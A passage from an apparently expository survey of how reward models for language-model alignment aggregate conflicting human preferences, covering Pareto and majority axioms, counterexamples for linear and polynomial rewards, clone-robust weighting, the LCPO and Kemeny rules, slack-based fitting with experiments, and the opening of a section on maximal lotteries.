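Whether this is a defect is debatable. Everyone ranks red first or second, while two of the five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrow majority. They also report the classic complaint that this gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones.

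### A unanimous preference that the linear fit reverses

Real reward models compute every response's score from a shared set of parameters, because separately fitted scores would not cover new responses. In 2024, Ge and colleagues proved that for linear rewards this constraint is enough to make the fitting method violate PO as well as PMC.

They consider any rule that picks θ to minimise

Σ n(a, b)·ℓ(r(b) − r(a)),

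where n(a, b) is the number of voters who prefer a to b, and ℓ is a nonnegative loss function. The Bradley-Terry loss is the case ℓ(x) = log(1 + e^x). Their theorem requires that ℓ take a value below ℓ(0) somewhere, and that it be either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex. Every such rule fails both axioms for some set of options and voters. The theorem covers hinge loss and exponential loss too. The voters' full rankings are available to the rule, so collecting more comparisons between the same options does not help.

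The counterexample starts with three options, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Suppose two thirds of the voters rank a over b over c, and one third rank them in reverse. A linear reward can give a and b any scores relative to c, so the fit is the same as if each option's score were chosen freely. By symmetry, the gap between a and b equals the gap between b and c. If that gap is t, the equation for a's win rate becomes σ(t) + σ(2t) = 4/3, so t is about 0.47. The fitted rewards are 0.94, 0.47 and 0, and the only vector that produces them is θ ≈ (0.47, 0), which gives the second feature no weight.

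Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each option: a′ = a + (−ε, 0), b′ = b + (−ε, 0) and c′ = c + (−ε, δε), for small positive ε and δ. The majority ranks the six options a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the minority ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Both groups prefer c′ to c, but they disagree about every other pair.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, parameter vectors of (0.5, 2) for the majority and (−1, 0) for the minority produce these rankings. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over all fifteen pairs gives θ ≈ (0.42, 0.09).

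| Option | Features | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Borda score | Fitted linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 2.95 | −1.9 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2.5 | −1 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 2.45 | −0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |

The fitted reward ranks c above c′, so it violates PO. It also violates PMC, because it does not return the majority's ranking even though that ranking is feasible. If each option's score could be set freely, c′ would tie with b′ and score well above c. A linear reward cannot do this because c′ is close to c in feature space. The reward of c′ minus that of c is −0.1θ₁ + 0.05θ₂, which is positive only if θ₂ is more than twice θ₁, and such a vector fits the other fourteen pairs worse. The fitted vector also lies outside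 the cone of the voters.

The general proof uses a limiting argument. At ε = 0, each copy coincides with its original. Every comparison in the core triple then appears four times, and the comparisons between an option and its own copy add only a constant, so the best θ is the same as for three options. This θ gives c′ a slightly lower reward than c whenever ε is positive. Because the best θ changes continuously, the reversal holds for every small enough positive ε. For losses other than Bradley-Terry, the proof also requires a majority size and a δ suited to the loss.

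The published proof gives the majority the wrong parameter vector, (1, 1). Under that vector the reward of c′ is −ε(1 − δ), which is negative, so these voters would prefer c to c′ and the preference for c′ over c would no longer be unanimous. The vector (δ, 2) gives c′ a reward of δε and produces the whole ranking as stated. The theorem still holds because the loss depends only on the rankings, and both rankings are feasible. In October 2026, Nasipuri and colleagues noted that the proof has an incorrect parameter value and that correcting it establishes the result.

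Halpern and colleagues argue that the failure matters even though unanimity among hundreds of annotators is rare, because a unanimous preference is the strongest signal of consensus that voters can give. The failure matters more when there are few voters. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, apply the model to training methods in which each voter is a written principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. With two or three principles, agreement is common, and a violation of PO then means that a response can receive a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

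### Long and frequent comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure with a one-voter example. The voter's parameter vector is (ε, 1), and the options are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−δ, δ). They restrict the reward's parameter vector to length 1.

When ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the only voter's rewards are 0.5 for a, 0.05 for c and 0 for b, so the voter ranks a first, c second and b third. The parameter vector of length 1 with the smallest Bradley-Terry loss is about (0.998, 0.055). It gives a reward of 0.998 to a, 0 to b and −0.094 to c, so it ranks b above c even though the voter prefers c to b.

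The loss is 1.34 at this vector and 1.68 at the voter's own direction scaled to length 1. Moving from the voter's direction to the fitted one raises the loss on the pair of b and c by 0.07 and lowers the loss on the other two pairs by 0.40. Those two pairs involve a, which is far from both b and c. A small turn of θ changes the reward gap by much more when the options are far apart, so the distant pairs determine the fit.

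Without the limit on length, the problem would not arise for a single voter, because the developer could multiply the voter's own vector by a large number and the loss on all three pairs would approach zero. When voters disagree about a and b, however, the loss contains terms for both a over b and b over a, so a large gap in either direction makes the loss large. If the disputed comparisons point in enough different directions, they keep θ short without any explicit limit.

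In the six-option example, the fourteen disputed pairs keep θ small, and the unanimous pair, c and c′, has a difference vector of length 0.11, compared with 2.24 for a and c. The model therefore predicts that a voter prefers c′ to c with probability 49%, although all voters do. Pairs that are compared often influence the fit just as pairs with long difference vectors do, because each comparison adds its own term to the loss.

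In two dimensions, with the Bradley-Terry loss and complete comparisons, a violation of PO requires at least four options. If three options do not lie on a line, a linear reward can produce any combination of reward gaps between them, so any finite optimum respects PO.

### Richer reward functions

Free scores satisfy PO and linear rewards do not. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, despite their added flexibility, can still fail both PO and PMC. This holds for every loss function that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at zero, which includes Bradley-Terry. Their example needs only two features and three voters. Two of the voters care only about the first feature, x, and the third cares only about the second, y.

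For degree k, the construction uses k(k + 1) + 2 options. It starts with two options at the same point and computes the best free scores that give those two equal rewards. It then places the other k(k + 1) options on k parallel lines, with k + 1 on each line, at points where the function −x − y equals those best scores. This linear function therefore achieves the lowest possible loss. No other polynomial of degree k or less achieves it, except this function plus a constant, because the difference between two such polynomials would have to vanish at more points than its degree allows.

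The last step moves one of the twin options slightly in the direction (1, 1). Every voter likes this move because it raises both features. But the best polynomial is still close to −x − y, so the moved option's reward falls.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for small neural networks. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network computes several linear functions of the features, replaces negative values with zero, and returns a weighted sum of the results. For every fixed width of two or more, PO can fail under some finite bound on the parameters, again with two features and three voters. The number of options in this construction grows roughly as the cube of the width. They conjecture that the result extends to networks of any fixed depth and width, and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

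These theorems apply when the reward class is fixed first and the options are then chosen to make it fail. If a finite list of options at distinct points is fixed first, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each option whatever score fits best, and the fit then ranks by Borda score and satisfies PO. So extra flexibility helps on a fixed set of comparisons, but it gives no guarantee when the number of options can also grow, as it normally can for a language model. The theorems also do not establish how often violations occur on realistic data.

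### Balancing the comparisons

If long and frequent comparisons cause the problem, a developer could try to balance the data instead of changing the reward or the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this works for linear rewards in an idealised case.

They extend PO from a list of options to every direction in feature space. If all voters like a move in direction x, the fitted reward must increase in that direction, even if the data contain no such comparison. Whenever the voters agree on at least one direction, this condition confines θ to the cone of the voters, as PO over lotteries does.

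Their theorem has the following assumptions:

- The voters and the fitted reward are all linear, and at least two voters have different directions.
- The comparisons cover every direction uniformly, and the data include every voter's preference in every direction.
- All difference vectors have the same length. Random lengths are also acceptable if they are bounded and their distribution is the same for every direction and voter.
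- The loss is convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero.

Under these assumptions, any θ that minimises the loss satisfies PO in every direction. Because the data are symmetric, among parameter vectors of a given length, one voter's share of the loss depends only on the angle between θ and that voter's parameter vector, and it falls as the angle shrinks. Suppose all voters like direction x but θ does not score it positively. Then we can turn θ towards x, keeping its length the same, so that its angle to every voter's parameter vector shrinks. This lowers every voter's share of the loss, so the original θ did not minimise the loss.

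For the Bradley-Terry loss, the same symmetry implies that the fitted θ points in the direction of the sum of the voters' parameter vectors, after each is scaled to length 1. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss is zero, so the average of x·σ(⟨θ, x⟩) over all directions x equals the average of x weighted by the share of voters who like x. The first average points along θ. The second is a sum with one term for each voter, and each term points along that voter's parameter vector and has the same length. With perfectly balanced data, fitting a reward to comparisons therefore adds up the voters' utilities, and the scaling determines each voter's weight.

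For the voters in the table, this sum points along (−0.17, 0.65), which ranks c′ above c, as all the voters prefer. But it ranks b above a, even though two-thirds of them prefer a. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that PMC can fail in this way under balanced data for any strictly convex loss that meets the other conditions.

They doubt that PMC is desirable here. If a share p of the voters has one parameter vector and the rest have another, PMC over all directions requires θ to point exactly along the first when p is above one half, and exactly along the second when p is below it. A tiny change in the electorate can then switch the reward from one vector's direction to the other's if p is near one half. The balanced fit moves smoothly between the two as p changes.

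The theorem depends on the difference vectors having equal lengths. If their directions are uniform but their lengths vary like the radius of an ellipse, the Bradley-Terry fit can violate PO for two voters with nearly opposite views and nearly equal weights. The abstract of the earlier conference version of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* named only uniform coverage as the condition. A developer can easily equalise the lengths by dividing each difference vector by its length before computing the loss, which does not change linear voters' preferences.

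Directions are harder to balance. A developer would have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many would be enough. Uniformity also depends on the embedding, because stretching one axis of the feature space changes which set of comparisons counts as uniform, and therefore how much weight each voter has in the sum. Hollender and Kraiczy also leave open whether an embedding has any natural standard of balance.

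### Near-duplicate options

Free scores avoid the failure of PO, but they still depend on which options are in the data. A Borda score is an average over opponents, so it changes when the mix of opponents changes.

Suppose the data in the colour example contain four almost identical shades of blue instead of one, and voters split evenly between any two of them. With one blue, red's Borda score is 0.63 and blue's is 0.57. With four, red's score falls to 0.52, because it is now compared with blue more often and with green less often, and each shade of blue scores 0.53. The fitted reward now ranks the blues first, although nobody's opinion of the three colours has changed.

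This is likely with language models because developers usually generate the responses by sampling from a model, which may produce the same answer in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of variants of an answer then reflects how the developer sampled and filtered the responses as well as what people want.

Procaccia and colleagues call a method *robust to approximate clones* if adding an option very close to an existing one barely changes any reward, and the two options receive nearly equal rewards. They prove that the standard penalised Bradley-Terry fit lacks this property. To remedy this, they weight each option by the share of the feature space that is closer to it than to any other option in the data. They then multiply each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of its two options, and apply the same weights to the penalty on large rewards.

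Their example is a square with sides of length 1 and options at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third option at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third option and its copy get 0.025 and 0.395, a total of 0.42, which is close to the third option's original 0.375.

The weighted fit ranks options by a weighted average win rate. Procaccia and colleagues prove that it is robust to approximate clones if each voter's reward changes gradually with distance in feature space and the data give the true win rate for every pair. In the colour example, red returns to first place if the four blues share the weight that one blue had. The weighting corrects for duplication, but it does not make the fit satisfy PMC.

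They also tried the method on one prompt, "Describe Paris", using OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to write the descriptions and simulate three types of annotator who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but descriptions about art did after the researchers added near-duplicates. The weighted fit gave each topic roughly the same reward in both cases. This shows that the problem can appear in a neural reward model, but the researchers added the near-duplicates deliberately and draw no conclusion about how common they are in practice.

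The weights also require somebody to choose an embedding, a measure of distance and the boundaries of the space. Halpern and colleagues describe this as replacing the task of finding duplicates with the task of specifying when two responses count as close.

### One label for each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, offer another defense of standard practice. They ask why reward models work so well if they violate so many axioms, and answer that annotation is expensive. Developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair of responses, and the recorded share of voters who prefer a to b is then always 0 or 1.

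When each pair has exactly one label and the developer samples all options equally often, an option's Borda score depends only on how many other options it beats. A Condorcet winner beats all the others, so it gets the highest reward. If the labels form a complete ranking, each option has one more win than the next, so the fit recovers that ranking. Xiao and colleagues conclude that with free scores and one label per pair, the standard fit satisfies PMC and always ranks a Condorcet winner first.

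The majority in this theorem is the majority of the labels on a pair, and here each pair has only one label, from one person. Suppose a random voter, drawn separately for each pair, labels the three pairs in the group of two camps. All three labels match the majority of the whole group with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. With probability 24%, the labels form a cycle and the three options get equal rewards. The theorem holds for the labels, but it gives little assurance that the fitted reward follows the majority of the group the annotators come from. A reward model that pools many similar comparisons by different people may come closer to the group's true shares, but it then also moves back towards Borda scores.

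PO fails in this setting, though for a less troubling reason. If the labels form a cycle, the fit gives a and b the same reward even if the only person who compared them prefers a. This violates unanimity only because a single label is unanimous by definition.

Xiao and colleagues themselves call the good behaviour of standard practice largely incidental. When each pair has several labels, they propose replacing those labels with the majority verdict before fitting. The fit then ranks options by the number of majority contests they win, a voting method known as the *Copeland rule*. With free scores and complete rankings from all voters, this method satisfies PO and PMC and ranks any Condorcet winner first. In the colour example, it returns the ranking blue, red, green. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers already take a majority vote this way and treat the discarded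 disagreement as noise.

That disagreement can be useful. Xiao and colleagues also propose an axiom called *preference matching*, which requires a policy to use response probabilities that reproduce all the pairwise shares, when such probabilities exist. If A and C are the only options and 60% of voters prefer A, a matching policy gives A with probability 60% and C with probability 40%. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit achieves this because the fitted reward gap is log 1.5, which makes probabilities proportional to e^r equal to 60% and 40%. A fit to the majority verdict uses only the fact that A wins, so without a penalty it pushes the gap towards infinity and the probability of C towards zero. But the ordinary fit fails a stronger axiom of theirs, which requires fairness between subgroups when no Bradley-Terry reward describes the data.

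Their guarantees for majority verdicts also require that each option's score can be set independently. Ge and colleagues had earlier analysed the same change to the loss for linear rewards, and found that it guarantees pairwise majority consistency (PMC) but can still violate Pareto optimality (PO).

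## The view that the group ranking should respect unanimity and majorities

Ge and colleagues argue that when people disagree because they hold different values, there is no true ranking for a fitted reward to approximate. They propose judging a rule by the axioms it satisfies for every profile. Kenneth Arrow made this axiomatic method central to social choice in 1951. Halpern and colleagues add that without axioms, developers leave the choice between competing values to the loss function, and that axioms make this choice explicit.

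Fitting a linear reward to individual comparisons guarantees neither PO nor PMC. Ge and colleagues first try to fix this by changing the data used in the loss.

### Fitting to majority verdicts

The new loss has one term for each pair of options with a majority verdict. The developer picks the θ that minimises

Σ ℓ(r(b) − r(a)),

where the sum runs over the pairs in which a majority prefers a to b. The size of the majority makes no difference, so 51% counts as much as 99%.

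Ge and colleagues prove that this guarantees PMC for any nondecreasing loss that falls below ℓ(0) somewhere. Suppose the majority verdicts form a ranking and some θ produces it. Scaling θ up widens every reward gap in the right direction, so every term falls towards the lowest value of ℓ. Any other ranking reverses at least one verdict, and that pair contributes at least ℓ(0) however long θ is. The best fit therefore returns the majority ranking. The minority's votes, which limit the length of θ in the ordinary loss, are not counted here.

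When the majority ranking is infeasible, the fit must reverse at least one majority verdict, and the loss does not distinguish unanimous verdicts from the others.

### Why majority verdicts are not enough

In ordinary voting, a rule that uses only majority verdicts can satisfy PO, as the Copeland rule does. If every voter prefers a to b, then a beats b and every option that b beats, so a wins more contests and ranks higher. This argument fails for linear rewards because the Copeland ranking may not be feasible. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule based only on majority verdicts fails PO.

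The proof uses nine options with four features, but five are enough to show the idea. Let P, Q, R and S have the feature vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and let M be their average, (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). M's reward is the average of the other four rewards, so every feasible ranking puts at least one of the four above M.

Suppose each of five voters ranks a favourite among P, Q, R and S first, M second, and the remaining three in alphabetical order, and no more than two voters share a favourite. Such rankings are always feasible. For example, a voter with weight 1 on the favourite's feature and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the others gives M a reward of 0.4, so M comes second.

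The majority ranking is then always M, P, Q, R, S, whichever options the voters favour. Only the voters who favour an option rank it above M, and at most two voters favour any one option, so M beats every other option. Likewise, only the voters who favour Q rank it above P, so P beats Q, and so on down the alphabet.

A rule that uses only these verdicts must return the same ranking every time, and that ranking puts some option above M. Suppose that option is P. Two of the five voters might favour Q, two R and one S. All five would then prefer M to P, so the rule violates PO. A rule that puts Q, R or S above M violates PO in the same way when the voters' favourites are the other three options.

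The theorem therefore covers the fit to majority verdicts.

### Filling the ranking from the top

A rule that satisfies both axioms must take into account which pairs are unanimous and which option wins each majority contest. Ge and colleagues propose one such rule with four steps, called *leximax Copeland subject to PO*, or LCPO.

1. Count the majority contests that each option wins. This number is its Copeland score.
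2. List the pairs on which all the voters agree.
3. For first place, take the option with the highest Copeland score and test whether some θ ranks it first while respecting every unanimous pair. If none does, test the option with the next highest score, and so on.
4. Fix the first option that passes, fill second place from the remaining options in the same way, and continue to the bottom.

Each test is a linear program like the one that checks whether a ranking is feasible. It searches for a θ that keeps the order of the options already placed, puts the tested option above every other unplaced option, and respects the unanimous pairs, with a reward gap of at least one unit in each comparison. With m options, there are at most m tests for first place, m − 1 for second place and so on, for a total of at most m(m + 1)/2.

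The case in which nobody favours P makes a small example.

| Voters | Parameter vector | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.3, 1, 0.2, 0.1) | Q, M, P, R, S |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.2, 1, 0.1) | R, M, P, Q, S |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 1) | S, M, P, Q, R |

The Copeland scores are 4 for M, 3 for P, 2 for Q, 1 for R and 0 for S. The only unanimous preference is for M over P.

The rule first tries M in first place. This fails because M's score is an average of other candidates' scores, and an average cannot exceed all the numbers it averages. The rule then tries P. Some θ ranks P first, but all five voters prefer M to P, so the unanimity constraint rules this out. Without that constraint, the rule would have accepted P and returned P, M, Q, R, S. The rule next tries Q, which passes because the first two voters' own parameter vector ranks it first. It then fills the remaining places to give Q, M, P, R, S.

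M is a Condorcet winner, yet it comes second. No linear rule could have placed it higher.

### What the rule guarantees

LCPO satisfies PO because every test requires the ranking to respect the unanimous pairs. The search never runs out of suitable rankings. At least one exists at the start, since each voter's own ranking is feasible and respects those pairs, and each step keeps at least one.

If the majority preferences form a feasible ranking, the option in first place wins m − 1 contests, the next wins m − 2, and so on. That ranking respects every unanimous pair, since a unanimous preference is also a majority preference. Every option therefore passes the first time it is tested, and LCPO returns the majority ranking, as PMC requires.

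Ge and colleagues prove that LCPO has two more properties. *Majority consistency* requires that if more than half the voters rank the same option first, the group does too. Such an option beats every other option head to head, so LCPO tests it first. It passes because the ranking of any voter who puts it first is feasible.

*Winner monotonicity* requires that if the group ranks an option *a* first, and a voter then moves *a* up, *a* stays first. Any option tested before *a* had failed. When a voter moves *a* up, no other option wins any additional contests, so nothing new comes before *a* in the testing order. The change may create new unanimous preferences for *a* over another option, but it cannot remove a unanimous preference for another option over *a*, because there was none if *a* came first. The constraints can therefore only become stricter, so the options that failed before fail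 again, and *a* still passes.

LCPO lacks a third property, *separability*, which requires that if two groups of voters produce the same ranking, the merged group produces it too. Ge and colleagues show that the Copeland rule violates separability, using an example with seven options and groups of five and three voters. Option a has a score of 5 and option b a score of 4 in the first group, and their scores are 6 and 5 in the second. When the groups merge, a has 5 and b has 6. In the first group, b beats a but loses two other contests by one vote each, and the second group's votes turn those losses into wins. If each of the seven options has its own feature, every ranking is feasible and LCPO coincides with the Copeland rule, so LCPO also violates separability.

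Separability seems a modest requirement for a developer who collects labels in batches. Without it, two batches can each yield the same reward ranking while the pooled data yields a different one.

*Leximax plurality*, another voting rule for the linear setting, fills the places in the same way as LCPO, but in order of first-place votes and without the unanimity constraint. Ge and colleagues show that it satisfies separability, majority consistency and winner monotonicity. However, it uses only each voter's first choice, so in the example with five voters it ranks M fourth, although M beats every other option.

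### Kemeny's rule

Another candidate is John Kemeny's 1959 rule, which returns the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters. Its linear version chooses only among feasible rankings. Ge and colleagues prove that this version satisfies PMC and separability. Separability holds because a ranking's disagreements with the merged group are the sum of its disagreements with the two parts.

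Kemeny's rule also satisfies PO in ordinary voting, but its linear version does not. The counterexample has six voters, seven features and twenty options in seven groups. The order within the first group depends only on whether θ₁ > θ₂, the order within the second on whether θ₂ > θ₃, and so on, up to the seventh, where it depends on whether θ₇ > θ₁. No parameter vector can have θ₁ > θ₂ > … > θ₇ > θ₁, so every linear reward reverses at least one group. All six voters have θ₁ > θ₂, and each reverses a different one of the other six groups.

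The first group has only two options, while each of the others has three. Reversing the first group therefore overrules six voters on one pair, while reversing another group overrules five voters on three pairs. In total, reversing the first group produces 24 disagreements and reversing another produces 30. Linear Kemeny therefore reverses the first group, the only one whose order all the voters agree on. This also breaks majority consistency, because every voter ranks the option they prefer in that pair first overall.

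A developer could restrict linear Kemeny to rankings that respect unanimous pairs, as LCPO does. This restores PO, but Ge and colleagues show that the rule then loses separability. A preference that is unanimous in one group can be disputed in the other, so merging the groups can remove a constraint that shaped the first group's ranking.

### Where the guarantees stop

For the group of two camps, LCPO returns A, B, C whether b is 0.7 or 0.45, as PMC requires. If the smaller camp became the majority, the result would switch to C, B, A. B can never come first, however good a compromise it is, because the axioms depend only on the direction of each preference. Those who favor adding up utilities would consider this the rule's main fault.

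The guarantees also cover only the listed options. LCPO fixes a ranking of those options, which many parameter vectors can produce. With b = 0.7, rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0 for A, B and C satisfy both axioms on the list. But they give the even lottery between A and C a reward of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for B, although every voter prefers B to the lottery. LCPO therefore does not guarantee the stronger form of PO that Hollender and Kraiczy apply to every direction in feature space.

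A ranking also doesn't determine what a trained model will do. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C give the same ranking as rewards of 10, 1 and 0. But if the original model gives each response with equal probability and β is 1, the trained model produces A 67% of the time with the first set of rewards and more than 99.9% of the time with the second. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that a reward with good aggregation properties may not lead to a policy with those properties.

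Ge and colleagues note that a developer using LCPO doesn't have to collect complete rankings, because the rule uses only majority verdicts and unanimous pairs, which the developer could estimate by sampling. Majority verdicts are reasonably easy to estimate, but unanimity is harder. If 80% of a population prefers a to b, five randomly chosen annotators will all prefer a about a third of the time, and LCPO would then treat the preference as binding. With hundreds of annotators, the unanimity constraint seldom matters.

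The rule also assumes that every voter's ranking is feasible. If the three options are at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line and all the voters like the middle one best, no linear reward ranks it first, so every test for first place fails and LCPO returns nothing. The assumption is hard to check without complete rankings, and it is a strong one when there are many more options than features.

PMC does not constrain the group ranking when majorities form a cycle, and how often that happens depends partly on the features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Annotators prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each with probability two thirds. A reward that uses only the first feature gives the first and third responses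 the same score. The second response wins half the time against these two taken together, so the cycle does not appear. Adding the second feature separates all three responses and reveals the cycle, which no reward can fit.

Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into the part caused by treating different responses as the same and the part caused by inconsistent preferences among the responses it can distinguish. As features become richer, their lower bound on the first part cannot rise and their lower bound on the second cannot fall, under a mild condition on how features are added. In their experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. A developer who enriches the embedding to make more rankings feasible may therefore also find more cycles, where PMC does not constrain the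 ranking. Some theorists resolve cycles with a lottery, while LCPO uses Copeland scores and breaks ties arbitrarily.

### Giving each option some slack

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that the voters' rankings are feasible. They keep a linear reward but add a separate correction, or *slack*, for each option:

r(c) = ⟨θ, x(c)⟩ + ε(c).

With enough slack any ranking is possible, so the goal is to find the smallest total slack, Σ|ε(c)|, that makes the reward satisfy the axioms. This minimum measures how far the voters' preferences are from anything a linear reward can express.

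The first of the two main programs takes a list of required preferences. For each preference of a over b, it constrains r(a) to exceed r(b) by at least a margin η. It also keeps every entry of θ between −1 and 1, because otherwise a developer could meet any margin for a feasible ranking by making θ longer.

Consider again the options at 0, 1 and 2, and suppose all the voters rank the middle one first, the right one second and the left one third. With η = 1, the best solution is θ = 0.5, with a slack of 1.5 for the middle option and none for the others. This gives rewards of 0, 2 and 1 from left to right. The total slack cannot be smaller, because the middle option must score at least 1.5 above the average of the other two, and the linear part always puts it exactly at that average.

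When majorities form a cycle, no reward can respect all their verdicts, so the list has to leave some out. Nasipuri and colleagues first consider dropping every majority verdict except the unanimous ones, which PMC allows. But then a single cycle means the reward no longer has to respect any non-unanimous majority, and even a Condorcet winner can lose. They prefer to order the options by how many majority contests each one loses, fewest first, and to drop only the verdicts that contradict this order. If every pair has a verdict, this method drops at most five times the minimum number needed to break all the cycles.

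This method ranks a above b whenever everyone prefers a to b, because any option that beats a also beats b, and b also loses to a, so b has more losses. A Condorcet winner has no losses and comes first. The reward with slack therefore satisfies PO, PMC and majority consistency, and ranks any Condorcet winner first, without assumptions about the voters or the features.

### How much slack is needed

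The first program needs at most η·⌊m²/4⌋ total slack for m options, where the brackets mean rounding down. This bound comes from setting θ to zero and spacing the options η apart, centred on zero, in an order that agrees with every verdict on the list. In the example with three options, the bound is 2η and the minimum is 1.5η.

Nasipuri and colleagues also construct cases that require total slack of at least half the bound. All the voters agree in these cases, but the options lie so close together that a θ of limited size can separate them by no more than η/2, and slack has to make up the rest of the margin η. The total slack can therefore grow with the square of the number of options, m. They point out that it stays below a constant if η is at most about 1/m². But the developer chooses η, so a small total is informative only relative to η.

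For the same reason, positive slack does not prove that a linear reward is impossible. The margin may just be too large for a θ of limited size. A more reliable test is to look for non-negative weights on the required preferences, not all zero, that make the weighted feature differences sum to zero. Some θ satisfies all the preferences exactly when no such weights exist. In the example on the line, everyone prefers the middle option to the other two. Moving to the middle changes the feature by −1 from the right and +1 from the left, so equal weights make the differences sum to zero.

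Compared with LCPO, the method solves one linear program instead of up to m(m + 1)/2, and it always returns an answer. The drawback is that a new response has no slack, so a developer can score it only with θ, and the guarantees do not apply to θ alone.

### Keeping only the linear part

Minimising the slack can produce a poor θ. In one of Nasipuri and colleagues' examples, four options lie at −3, −2, −1 and 60 on a line, and a single voter ranks them in the order −1, −2, 60, −3. With η = 1, the first program returns θ ≈ −0.016 and a total slack of about 3.03. On its own, this θ misorders four of the six pairs, whereas any positive θ would misorder only two.

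The second program therefore adds a penalty for the linear part's mistakes. For each required preference of a over b, it calculates how far ⟨θ, x(a) − x(b)⟩ falls short of η, then minimises the total slack plus λ times the sum of these shortfalls. In the example, with λ = 30, it returns θ ≈ 0.016, which gets only two pairs wrong, and the total slack rises to 4.95. Counting mistakes directly would be more exact but would require an integer program, which is much harder to solve. However large λ is, the total slack stays below (η + Δ√d)·⌊m²/4⌋, where Δ is the largest distance between the two options in any required preference and d is the number of features.

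The sum of shortfalls is a loss on majority verdicts, so the theorem against such rules also applies here. In the example with P, Q, R, S and M, the majority verdicts are the same whichever options the voters favour, so either program always returns the same θ. That θ ranks at least one other option level with or above M, and there is a set of voters who unanimously prefer M to that option. The slack can correct the ranking of the five options, but the part of the reward that the developer deploys can still violate PO. LCPO's θ cannot violate PO on the listed options if all the voters' rankings are feasible.

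### Experiments with the slack method

Nasipuri and colleagues compare both programs with a linear Bradley-Terry reward. They remove the slack and count how many of the required preferences θ alone reverses. The required preferences are the unanimous ones and the majority preferences that remain after cutting cycles.

In the main synthetic experiment, 11 simulated voters ranked 50 options, each with 25 random features. A random linear utility produced a reference ranking, and each voter's ranking was a noisy copy of it. Across 20 random seeds and noise levels from none to the maximum, the second program had the lowest rate of reversals. The Bradley-Terry reward had a substantially higher rate, and the gap widened as the voters' rankings became more dispersed.

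The real data come from the Machine Deliberation dataset, which Google DeepMind collected for research on helping groups find common ground. It contains 2,710 elections. In each election, five people rank four statements that a language model wrote about a topic. Each trial samples 500 elections, or 2,000 statements, and represents each statement and its question by 768 features from a standard text-embedding model. The programs use η = 0.00001 and compare only statements from the same election.

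The second program's θ reversed 1.39% of the required preferences, compared with 1.59% for the first program's θ and 17.51% for the Bradley-Terry reward. Nasipuri and colleagues describe the improvement over Bradley-Terry as a 16.12% reduction, but 16.12 is the difference in percentage points; the relative reduction is about 92%. The second program was also faster, taking about 12 minutes rather than 50.

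The comparison favours the new method in several ways. The second program minimises something close to the quantity the experiment measures, while the Bradley-Terry loss fits the reward to the share of voters on each side. Nasipuri and colleagues limit the Bradley-Terry weights to between −1 and 1 and stop the optimiser after at most 100 steps, and either restriction may have made that reward worse. They also report no results for elections left out of the fitting, so the experiment does not test how well θ ranks new statements.

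The number of features matters greatly. Nasipuri and colleagues compressed the embeddings and repeated the experiment with the same number of elections. The table shows the percentage of preferences that the second program and the Bradley-Terry reward each reversed.

| Features | All required preferences: second program | All required preferences: Bradley-Terry | Unanimous only: second program | Unanimous only: Bradley-Terry |
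|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.5 | 25.7 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| 200 | 22.1 | 24.4 | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| 250 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| 500 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| 768 | 1.4 | 17.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

With 150 features, the overall advantage is only about two percentage points, so much of the improvement at 768 features may come from having enough free weights to fit these particular elections.

In all four compressed versions, the Bradley-Terry reward reverses fewer unanimous preferences than the method designed to protect them. A likely reason is that the Bradley-Terry loss includes every vote, so a pair with five votes on one side affects θ strongly, while the votes on a pair split three to two nearly cancel. The second program penalises a shortfall equally in both cases, so it will reverse one unanimous preference to satisfy two narrow majorities. A developer who cares more about unanimity could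 increase the penalty for unanimous pairs, but Nasipuri and colleagues do not test this.

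## The view that the group should choose a lottery no other lottery beats

When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, any single choice overrules a majority. Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 that a group in this position should choose by lottery, with probabilities set so that no other lottery can beat it in a majority contest. Voting theorists call such a lottery a *maximal lottery*. Peter Fishburn developed the theory in 1984.

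### The majority margin game

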